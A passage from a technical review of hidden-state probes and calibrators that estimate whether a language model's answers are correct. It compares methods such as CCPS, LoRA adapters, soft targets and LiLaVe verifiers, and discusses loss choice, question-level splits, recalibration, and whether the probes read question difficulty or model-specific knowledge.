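The contrastive loss seems to have mattered more than the additional layers. On TriviaQA, the convolutional version classified 75.1 percent of answers correctly at a cut-off of 0.5 with the contrastive loss and 62.7 percent without it. An existing classifier that read only the last hidden state reached 59.6 percent. Across all six datasets, reading every layer without the contrastive loss gave accuracy 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the existing classifier's, but ECE was worse on four of the datasets. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy by another 12 to 19 points. The comparison covers only one target model.

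### Features from perturbed hidden states

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, start from the idea that a confident model's choice of words should survive a push. Their method, CCPS, takes the last layer's hidden state H that produced each answer token t. It computes the direction d in which the probability of t falls fastest, and moves the state along it in five steps:

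H + εd, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

After each step, it recalculates the probabilities of all tokens. The features include the model's initial uncertainty, how far the probabilities shift, and how large a push it takes to make another token the most likely.

A case with only two possible tokens, A and B, shows what the last feature measures. If the model's output layer is a plain matrix that gives the tokens scores z_A and z_B, and A is ahead, the choice flips at

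ε = (z_A − z_B) / ‖w_A − w_B‖,

where w_A and w_B are the rows of the matrix for the two tokens. The required push is just A's lead divided by a constant. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the response depends on many competitors and contains more detail. But CCPS computes every feature from the last hidden state, the chosen token and the fixed output layer. It cannot add information that these lack, though it may put the information into a form that a small network can learn from more easily.

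That network is a multilayer perceptron for multiple-choice answers and a convolutional network for longer ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues train it with a contrastive loss for 5,000 steps and with cross-entropy for another 5,000. CCPS had about 55 percent lower ECE than the strongest earlier method and an AUROC 6 percentage points higher, averaged over four target models and three test sets. The advantage was less consistent for open-ended questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, CCPS reached an AUROC of 69.3 percent, while a version of Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning reached 70.9 percent.

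### Adapters inside the model

Kapoor and colleagues compared three predictors that change the language model to different degrees. The first is a small network that takes the last layer's hidden states as input, with the language model frozen. The second adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), so training can also change the hidden states. The third uses the same adapters but asks the model a multiple-choice question about whether the answer is correct. The model replies "i" for no or "ii" for yes, and the probabilities of these tokens give the score.

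An adapter leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W + (α/r)BA.

Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536. They penalised the adapted model for departing from the original's predictions. Averaged over six models, this penalty reduced the ECE from 29.9 to 10.8 percent and raised the AUROC from 70.2 to 71.6. Each training run used four graphics processors and took about one to three days of processor time in total.

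The frozen network beat the simpler baselines on multiple-choice exam questions, but it did much worse than the adapters when the model wrote its own answers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that frozen states are usually not enough. However, their network read only the last layer, and reading a middle layer or an exact answer token might have narrowed the gap.

They also tested how much a predictor can learn from the question alone. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so only the question could help predict the label. The adapted model with the yes-or-no question then did about as well as the frozen network, and clearly worse than it had with the real answers. Much of a weaker calibrator's performance could therefore come from recognising hard questions.

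The original model, not the adapted copy, should write the answers. The adapted copy then reads each question and answer and scores the pair. This still requires access to the weights of the target model or a stand-in model.

Access to hidden states can help even without a trained predictor. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, ask a model to rate its answer from 0 to 9. They convert the hidden states of several upper layers into scores for the ten digits, average these over the layers and compute the expected rating. They use no labelled answers to fit this rating itself. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, the expected rating had an ECE of 1.7 percent but an AUROC of 61.5, so it was close to the model's accuracy on average but often failed to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

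### Soft targets

A 0-or-1 label y is a noisy target when the model's success depends partly on chance. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by sampling. They cut off the model's written reasoning at several points and sample K immediate answers at each point. The target Y is the share of those K answers that are correct. A two-layer network takes the last layer's hidden state at the cut and learns to predict Y using the cross-entropy loss, with Y in place of y.

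If 7 of 10 answers are correct, the loss is smallest at p = 0.7. Training on this target is equivalent to training on ten copies of the hidden state, seven labeled 1 and three labeled 0. When the true success rate is one half, the target's standard deviation falls from 0.5 with one sample to 0.16 with ten.

It takes less work to label every reasoning step by whether the final answer is correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does this for one of its probes, with 144,000 reasoning traces. Sound early steps then get the label 0 if the model goes wrong later. The label is still a valid target for estimating the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, because it is the outcome of one sampled continuation from that step.

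A soft target is the share of the model's continuations from a given point in the text that are correct, so it should not be used as the label for a finished answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Glasgow", and the model would go on to say "Glasgow" 4 times in 10 and "York" 6 times. The target before the answer is 0.4, but once the model has written "York", the label is 0.

Averaging a probe's scores over several answers is a poor substitute for grading the answers. Xi and colleagues compared these averages with the accuracy of graded samples and found that averaging over more answers barely reduced the error. Most of the error was therefore bias, which averaging does not remove.

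### Cross-entropy or Brier loss

Radharapu and colleagues train their linear probes on the Brier score instead of cross-entropy, so the loss for each verdict is (p − y)². If the probe gives 0.99 to an answer with the label 0, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 and the Brier loss is only 0.98. As p approaches 1 for such an answer, the cross-entropy loss grows without limit, so a few mislabelled answers can strongly influence the probe.

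Their probe is a linear regression trained on 4,000 verdicts, with its output cut off at 0 and 1 instead of passed through a sigmoid function. For a judge based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ECE on questions with objective answers was 0.037 with the Brier loss and 0.150 with cross-entropy. But on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, cross-entropy was better (0.065 against 0.120). It also had the lower ECE there for the two other judges in this comparison, and for one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, it was slightly better on the objective questions too (0.129 against 0.133). Which loss works better thus seems to depend on the judge and the questions, and recalibration can correct some of the difference afterwards.

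### Splitting by question

When the data contain several answers to each question, all the answers to a question must go into the same part of the split. Suppose a researcher has ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the target model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. If the researcher split the answers at random, a predictor that only memorises which questions the model gets right would have an AUROC of 1, because nearly every test question would also appear in training. On new questions, the same predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5.

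Hidden states make such memorising easy because they encode the content of the question. States from the same piece of reasoning are also strongly correlated. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trains probes to predict the effect of transplanting hidden states, therefore splits the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four.

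The leak can be large. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* ran about two thirds of one probe's main evaluations on reasoning traces from that probe's own training data, so it adds a separate evaluation on held-out problems. Preprocessing can also let test answers influence the features, so the code study fits its rescaling and principal components on the training portion only.

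### Recalibrating on held-out answers

A probe's scores on its own training answers are too extreme, so recalibration needs answers from outside the training set. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 answers for temperature scaling. A careful researcher divides the questions into four parts, one each for training the probe, choosing the layer and token, recalibrating, and testing.

Recalibration is essential if the probe was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in *LUMOS*, because its scores then assume that the model is right half the time. If the model's real accuracy is π, and correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same as in training, the probe's log-odds are too high by −ln(π / (1 − π)). At Qwen3-14B's 6.6 percent accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, the excess is 2.65, so a score of 0.8 should be 0.22. Platt scaling can correct this by changing its constant term.

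### Running cost

A trained linear probe adds almost no computation. Qwen3-14B needs roughly 28 billion arithmetic operations to process one token, while a probe on its 5,120-number hidden states needs about 10,000 per answer. Radharapu and colleagues found that their sampling baselines worked best with ten verdicts, so their probe needed about a tenth of the computation those baselines did. Semantic entropy with ten samples also requires up to 45 comparisons between pairs of answers to group them by meaning.

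More elaborate designs save less computation. An adapted model has to process the question and answer again, though it doesn't have to generate another answer. CCPS computes a gradient for every answer token and runs the output layer five more times. Finding the exact answer tokens can take another model call. Memory use also depends on the design. Storing the hidden states from all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B takes 204,800 numbers for a single token and about a billion for 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

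Most of the work comes before the calibrator is used, when the researcher generates and grades thousands of answers. Soft targets require K times as many answers. Radharapu and colleagues warn that further training of the target model can change its hidden states, so the researcher may have to retrain the probe.

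## How well hidden-state calibrators work

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), short for "I know". They also studied P(True), which rates one proposed answer.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cite this work as evidence that a model's hidden state after a statement strongly predicts whether the statement is correct. An external calibrator has a different task, because it has to predict the mistakes of one particular model, while the truth of a statement doesn't depend on which model reads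 it.

According to Xi and colleagues, most of the later evidence came from models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, and most of it concerned discrimination rather than calibration. They set out to measure both in reasoning models.

### Probe scores and stated confidence

Xi and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. For each model, they trained a linear probe on about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, after the model has written out its reasoning. Each model then answered 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, ten times per question: TriviaQA, SimpleQA-Verified, EntityQuestions (simple facts about people, places and things) and NQ-open (questions that people typed into Google).

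The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Question set | Answers correct | ECE: stated | ECE: probe | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe | Brier: stated | Brier: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.177 |
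| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.705 | 0.532 | 0.076 |

The probe is better than the model's stated confidence on every measure and every dataset, and the same is true for Ministral-3-8B. On TriviaQA, Ministral's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.247 and an AUROC of 0.669, while its probe had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.919.

Recalibration could have produced part of this improvement. On TriviaQA, isotonic regression brings the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence down to about the probe's level, as described earlier, without changing the AUROC. But the Brier score falls only to 0.128, well short of the probe's 0.081. Xi and colleagues show where the rest comes from by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

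Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the bins' accuracy varies around the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. On TriviaQA, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.052 − 0.059 + 0.194 for the stated confidence and 0.001 − 0.116 + 0.197 for the probe. About half of the probe's advantage comes from better resolution, which cannot be improved by rescaling the stated confidence.

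On the hardest questions, those in SimpleQA-Verified, the probe does worse than a constant guess. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, always guessing a has a Brier score of a(1 − a). That is 0.198 on TriviaQA, 0.196 on EntityQuestions, 0.246 on NQ-open and 0.062 on SimpleQA-Verified. The probe clearly beats the constant on the first three sets, but its score on SimpleQA-Verified is 0.076. It probably overestimates the model's chance of being right there, because it was trained on questions that the model usually gets right. Finding the right constant requires some labelled answers, so the probe may still be the better choice for questions of unknown difficulty.

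Missing data and grading errors do not explain the results. Qwen3-14B failed to give a usable confidence score for 28 percent of its NQ-open answers, but the gap between methods remained when Xi and colleagues compared them on the same questions. People checked 200 of the automatic grades and found one clear error.

Small test sets tend to make a good calibrator look worse than it is, because random variation within bins adds to the gaps that ECE measures. The same probe had an ECE of 0.015 on all 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500.

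Xi and colleagues tested how well visible features predict correctness by fitting a logistic regression to the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA, which is better than stated confidence alone but well below the probe.

In one forecasting study, a probe improved calibration without improving discrimination. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis built from Qwen3-8B to predict events from news articles. Some of the researchers work for Eternis. The model writes out its reasoning, names an outcome and states a probability. It was right about 37 percent of the time, but its average stated confidence was near 50 percent.

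Their probe pools information from all the tokens of the reasoning. Let X be the matrix with one hidden state per row, for N tokens, and let L and R be two narrow matrices that training adjusts. The probe computes

(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR),

which averages, over tokens, the products of pairs of learned features. A linear layer turns these averages into a score. This can reveal whether two features tend to be high at the same tokens, which a plain average of hidden states can't.

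On 302 test questions with ten forecasts each, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 percent. But the two methods ranked forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the stated probabilities might have improved calibration about as much. The published comparison did not adjust the stated probabilities this way.

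Probes had a clearer advantage with two general-purpose models on the same kind of forecasting question. The probe's AUROC was 0.768 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for the models' stated probabilities. Part of this advantage may come from answers or probabilities that the models wrote partway through their reasoning, which a probe could pick up. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95 percent interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero. Only 423 of the 2,960 forecasts from GLM-4.7-Flash remained.

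### Intermediate answers in mathematics and logic

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and tries another approach. Zhang and colleagues used such words to divide the reasoning into pieces, each with one intermediate answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted these answers and marked them right or wrong. The calibrator, a small neural network, uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece to predict whether the answer is right. A linear probe was enough in many cases.

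Zhang and colleagues tested six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. When the training and test problems came from the same set, the ECE was between 0.01 and 0.14. They describe it as below 0.1, but three of the 24 results are 0.13 or 0.14. Two of these are on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the test set had only 30 problems, so the sampling effect that Xi and colleagues observed may account for some of the error.

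Discrimination varied more. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on the competition problems in MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, it was above 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning early. Whenever the 8-billion-parameter model reached an intermediate answer to a MATH problem, the probe scored it, and the first answer to score above a threshold became the final one. With a threshold of 0.9, the model wrote 19 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6 percent. With 0.85, it wrote about 24 percent fewer and got 88.2 percent right. With 0.8, it got 87.4 percent right, compared with about 82.5 percent when it stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers and used roughly the same number of tokens.

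The researchers conclude that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use. However, a probe that only measured how easy the problem is could also produce the saving, without recognising the right answer when it appears. It would end the reasoning early on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones.

### Predictions before the answer exists

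A model's hidden states carry considerable information about whether it will succeed before it has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks. The model's first program passed the tests on 40.1 percent of them. A probe that read only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length was removed.

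These figures are averages over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. The reported margin of 0.008 around the 0.881 probably understates the uncertainty, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. The tasks also vary in difficulty, and the study controls only for prompt length, so a probe could do well by recognising hard tasks, without any information about the program the model was going to write.

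Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, likewise trained linear probes on hidden states from the question alone to predict whether the answer would be correct. For the forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues compared probes at different points and got an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, essentially the same as the 0.756 of the probe that also uses the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have added almost nothing to the ranking of the forecasts.

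This may be because the forecasts change little during reasoning. On 67 percent of test questions, a larger version of the forecaster gave the same answer when made to respond immediately as it gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

In mathematics, a probe can predict correctness more accurately as the model gets closer to its answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each paragraph to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. On MATH, it classified 79 percent correctly at the end of a piece of reasoning, about 69 percent halfway through and about 65 percent a tenth of the way in. These percentages are hard to judge on their own, because always predicting "right" would score about 77 percent. The loss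 function also gave extra weight to wrong answers, which were rarer, and this can lower overall accuracy while helping the probe recognize them.

### The question or the answer

An extreme example shows how much of a high AUROC can come from telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and a calibrator scores the answers as follows.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score for every answer |
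|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Exactly 90 percent of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, as are exactly 10 percent of those with a score of 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the 10 right answers with each of the 10 wrong ones, which gives 100 pairs. In 9 × 9 = 81 pairs, the right answer is from question 1 and the wrong one is from question 2, so the right answer scores higher. In 9 + 9 = 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. In the last pair, the right answer to question 2 scores lower than the wrong answer to question 1. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

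This calibrator is excellent by the usual measures, but it gives the one wrong answer to question 1 the same score as the nine right ones, and its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question is therefore the same as picking at random, which is right half the time on average, while a perfect selector would find a right answer to both questions.

Xi and colleagues found that their probe behaves somewhat like this calibrator, although it can compare answers to some extent. They measured this ability on questions for which a model's ten samples included both right and wrong answers. In a separate test, they drew 32 answers to each question and compared selecting the one with the highest probe score with majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

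| | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: AUROC over all answers | 0.948 | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Probe: within-question AUROC | 0.743 | 0.700 | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| Answer frequency: within-question AUROC | 0.706 | 0.683 | 0.610 | 0.512 |
| Highest probe score among 32: correct | 77.8% | 31.5% | 45.8% | 7.4% |
| Majority vote among 32: correct | 77.1% | 30.6% | 49.2% | 7.7% |
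| At least one of 32 correct | 87.9% | 44.7% | 69.5% | 24.6% |

Across the four sets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scores the right one higher about 65 percent of the time. Counting how often each answer occurs does about as well, with an AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen3-14B and 0.669 for Ministral-3-8B.

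In the selection test, too, neither the probe nor majority voting is consistently better, and both often fail to pick a correct answer when the 32 candidates include one. On NQ-open, a perfect selector would be right on 69.5 percent of the questions, about 20 points more than majority voting.

These results seem to conflict with those of Orgad and colleagues, who got large gains on some groups of questions by using a probe to pick from 30 answers. But their probe read the tokens of the answer itself, while Xi and colleagues' probe reads the token just before the answer. Orgad and colleagues' target models also answered without long written reasoning. The largest gains were on questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, and such questions may be too few to change overall accuracy much.

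Probes have particular trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice exam questions with the options in four different orders. The probe was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.030, but where the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's average score was 0.67. A low overall ECE can therefore hide a group of wrong answers with high scores, and repeated sampling doesn't catch these errors either.

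### Calibrating to capability

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, propose calibrating scores to a model's success rate on a question. They call a score capability-calibrated if it matches μ, the share of the model's answers that are correct when it answers question x many times. The usual kind of calibration, which they call response calibration, compares the score with the correctness of a single answer.

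The two are closely related when the calibrator gives every answer to a question the same score s. With μ as the true probability, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score becomes

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The term (s − μ)² is the error in estimating the model's capability. The term μ(1 − μ) comes from the randomness of drawing one answer, and no choice of s can reduce it. In the two-question example, the capability error is 0 and the ordinary Brier score is 0.09, all of it from chance. A calibrator that gives different scores to different answers to the same question can score below 0.09, and one that recognised every right answer would reach 0, but capability calibration does not measure that ability.

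Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 answers per question for three models on seven question sets. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the question's last token, averaged across layers. As an alternative, they asked each model to state the probability that it could answer the question, and recalibrated the stated probability with isotonic regression.

The probe had the lowest error on all seven sets for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and on five for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recalibrated stated confidence matched or beat the probe on all seven, with an error of 0.055 on AIME compared with the probe's 0.097. This may be because gpt-oss-20b can reason about a question before stating a number, while the probe reads a hidden state from before any reasoning. However, the probe takes less computation than generating a single token.

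All of the probes beat Yang and colleagues' baseline, a random score between 0 and 1, but that baseline is weak. If m is the average accuracy and σ² is the variance of μ across questions, the random score has an expected error of

σ² + 1/12 + (m − 1/2)².

Always guessing the mean, m, gives an error of σ², which is at least 1/12 (0.083) lower than the random score's error. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the random score's error for Qwen3-8B was 0.211, so the constant guess's error would have been at most 0.128. The probe, with an error of 0.157, did worse than the constant guess, even though it beat the published baseline.

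An estimate of μ, the chance that a single attempt is right, helps in deciding how many attempts to allow. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, which is 0.81 when μ = 0.1 and k = 16. Someone who saw only one attempt would see a wrong answer nine times out of ten and might wrongly conclude that more attempts were pointless.

Yang and colleagues used this formula to predict success on MATH problems within 64 attempts. For gpt-oss-20b, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.003 using the probe's estimate of μ and 0.044 using the result of one attempt. They also used estimates of μ to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems. In that test, the model's stated confidence worked about as well as the probe, so this use does not require access to hidden states.

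A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the probability that that particular answer is correct. The success rate on the question, μ, is a reasonable substitute when the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It is least informative when μ is close to one half.

### Probes as verifiers

A verifier is a model that scores proposed solutions so that a system can choose between them. Developers often use a second large language model as the verifier. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a small predictor called LiLaVe. Their results are more favourable to probes than those from Xi and colleagues' selection test.

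LiLaVe reads 80 hidden states from each solution, taken from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens. A set of decision trees scores each state, and LiLaVe averages the scores. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 solutions for each type of problem. On five sets of mathematics problems, it predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B's solutions were correct with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.93. Llama's own ratings of its solutions had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.79. Two language models that other researchers had trained as verifiers, each on more than 250,000 examples, did about as well as LiLaVe, at 0.73 to 0.90. They were probably at a disadvantage, however, because they had been trained on solutions by other models.

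The AUROC also depends on the temperature used to generate the solutions. On school mathematics problems, it was 0.742 when both training and test solutions used a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and 0.91 at a temperature of 1.1, where the choice of token is much more random. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the additional errors at high temperatures are easier to detect.

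The selection test sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and chose an answer in three ways. Majority voting counts each solution once. Weighted voting adds up the LiLaVe scores of the solutions that share an answer. Best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score. Suppose seven solutions give one answer and score 0.3 each, while five give another and score 0.6 each. The totals are 2.1 and 3.0, so weighted voting picks the second answer, whereas majority voting picks the first.

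Weighted voting was the most accurate method on all four sets of problems in this test, with the largest margin on MATH. This is evidence that LiLaVe can distinguish between solutions to the same problem. If it gave them all the same score, weighted voting would give the same result as a majority vote. But on two of the sets the margin was small, and it shrank as the number of solutions grew.

Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, and with larger numbers of solutions it also did worse than plain majority voting. A likely explanation, from Piotrowski and colleagues, is that more solutions increase the chance that a wrong one gets a very high score, and best-of-n relies entirely on the highest score. Voting is less sensitive to a single mistake by the verifier.

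Xi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trivia answers when they trained Qwen3-14B to state its probe's scores as its confidence. With 16 answers per question, weighted voting was right 79.1 percent of the time, majority voting 78.6 percent and the most confident answer 77.8 percent. The difference between the two kinds of voting could be due to chance.

The gains from LiLaVe may be larger in mathematics because a wrong solution often contains a faulty step, which could be detectable from the hidden states. A wrong answer to a factual question can come from reasoning that looks much like the reasoning behind a right answer. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here compares the two kinds of task with the same model and probe.

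LiLaVe's scores also helped in choosing which solutions to have the model correct. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to correct every solution lowered its accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model made many correct solutions wrong. Asking it to correct only low-scoring solutions raised accuracy substantially on two of the four sets and slightly on the others. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the set, so a user would have to tune it on labelled problems of the same kind.

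## Whether the model's own hidden states add anything

A probe can predict a model's mistakes without using information found only in that model. In the BlenderBot study, for example, a calibrator given only text did as well as one given hidden states. A successful probe may be using any of four kinds of information, and each has a test that helps to isolate it.

| What the probe may be reading | Example | Test |
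|---|---|---|
| The topic or format of the question | The model is better at science than at history | Predict from a small text encoder that holds few facts, or test on new topics |
| How hard the question is for any model | The question concerns an obscure person | Predict with another language model |
| The model's own opinion of its answer | The model would say "yes" if asked whether the answer is right | Look at answers about which the model's opinion is wrong |
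| Model-specific information about correctness | The model has learned a fact that similar models have not | Compare its hidden states with another model's on questions that only one of the two gets right |

Only model-specific information requires access to the target model's hidden states. Without that access, a user can still get the topic from the question, estimate the difficulty with another model, and ask the target model whether its answer is correct.

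### The topic and format of the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes patterns in popular question sets that let a probe predict correctness from the question alone. A model that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no open-ended ones, so a probe can predict better by recognising the format. If the model is strong in science and weak in history, the probe can use the question's topic in the same way. The probe can also learn which topics have incomplete answer keys, which mark some correct answers wrong.

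To estimate the total effect of such patterns, Seo and colleagues use sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It turns a question into a vector that reflects its topic and type, but it is too small to hold many facts. They train a small network on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. The network has no access to LLaMA's hidden states, so its AUROC indicates how far the question alone can go. They call this figure the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. A second network learns from LLaMA's hidden states, and the difference is their estimate of what the model's own state contributes:

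model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from hidden states − AQE.

The table gives the results for ParaRel, a set of short factual questions.

| ParaRel test questions | AQE (sBERT) | LLaMA's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| New topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

When the test questions cover familiar topics, sBERT's margin over chance is more than four fifths of the probe's. The probe's AUROC of 0.888 is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA's hidden states contain information about what it knows. On new topics, both predictors do much worse, and the difference between them doubles. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes make more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone.

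The subtraction doesn't quite support that conclusion, because AUROCs do not add up. Suppose that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The AUROC is then Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two independent sources of information combine as

z² = z₁² + z₂².

On familiar topics, z is 0.94 for sBERT and 1.21 for the probe. The information that sBERT lacks would have a z of about 0.77 on its own, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78. On new topics, the same calculation gives 0.69. By this rough measure, the hidden states add a good deal more than the 0.062 difference suggests, and they add less on new topics than on familiar ones.

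Even this remainder may not be specific to the model. LLaMA's hidden states probably capture more detail about a question than sBERT's vectors do, including how obscure its subject is, and another large model's hidden states might do the same.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested how much a probe can learn from only the names and nouns in a question. They replaced each question with "This text discusses..." followed by those words, ran the target model on it, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On TriviaQA, this probe kept 75 percent of the full-question probe's margin over chance. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC was about 0.49, no better than chance. Words such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard a calculation is.

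### Questions that are hard for any model

Models learn from similar texts, so they tend to lack the same obscure facts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and grouped the subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. About 95 percent of the completions were wrong in the least-viewed group, compared with 48 percent in the most-viewed. Page views alone separated correct completions from the most common kind of false one with an AUROC of 0.87, while a probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.93.

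Another language model may be able to judge such difficulty as well as the target model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* using MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's, with about 10,000 graded answers for each pairing. One version of the predictor reads only the question, and the other also reads the target's full written answer. The table gives the AUROC.

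| Predictor | Llama's correctness, from question | Qwen's correctness, from question | Llama's correctness, with answer | Qwen's correctness, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen is a better predictor than Llama in every column, including those for Llama's own answers. When the models are given the answers to read, Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5 percent of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3 percent.

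They also report the share of correct predictions, which is 77.6 percent when Llama predicts its own correctness from the question alone and 78.2 percent when Qwen predicts Llama's. This measure is less useful because always predicting that Llama is right would do about as well.

Averaging the table's results over both models' answers removes the difference in strength between the two predictors. When they see only the question, Qwen scores 0.031 higher than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answers are correct, and Llama scores 0.006 lower than Qwen on Llama's answers. The average advantage of self-prediction is therefore (0.031 − 0.006) / 2, or about 0.013. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.005 and 0.009. These figures have no error bars, so the advantage could be very small or zero. When the predictors also read the answers, self-prediction scores about 0.017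 lower than prediction by the other model.

A likely reason for the disadvantage is that a model repeats its factual errors when it judges its own answers. A model that has wrongly learned that York was the European City of Culture in 1990 will probably judge "York" correct, whereas a model that has learned the right answer can reject it. Tests without fine-tuning show a similar pattern. Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 when judging its own answers and 0.736 when judging Mistral-7B's.

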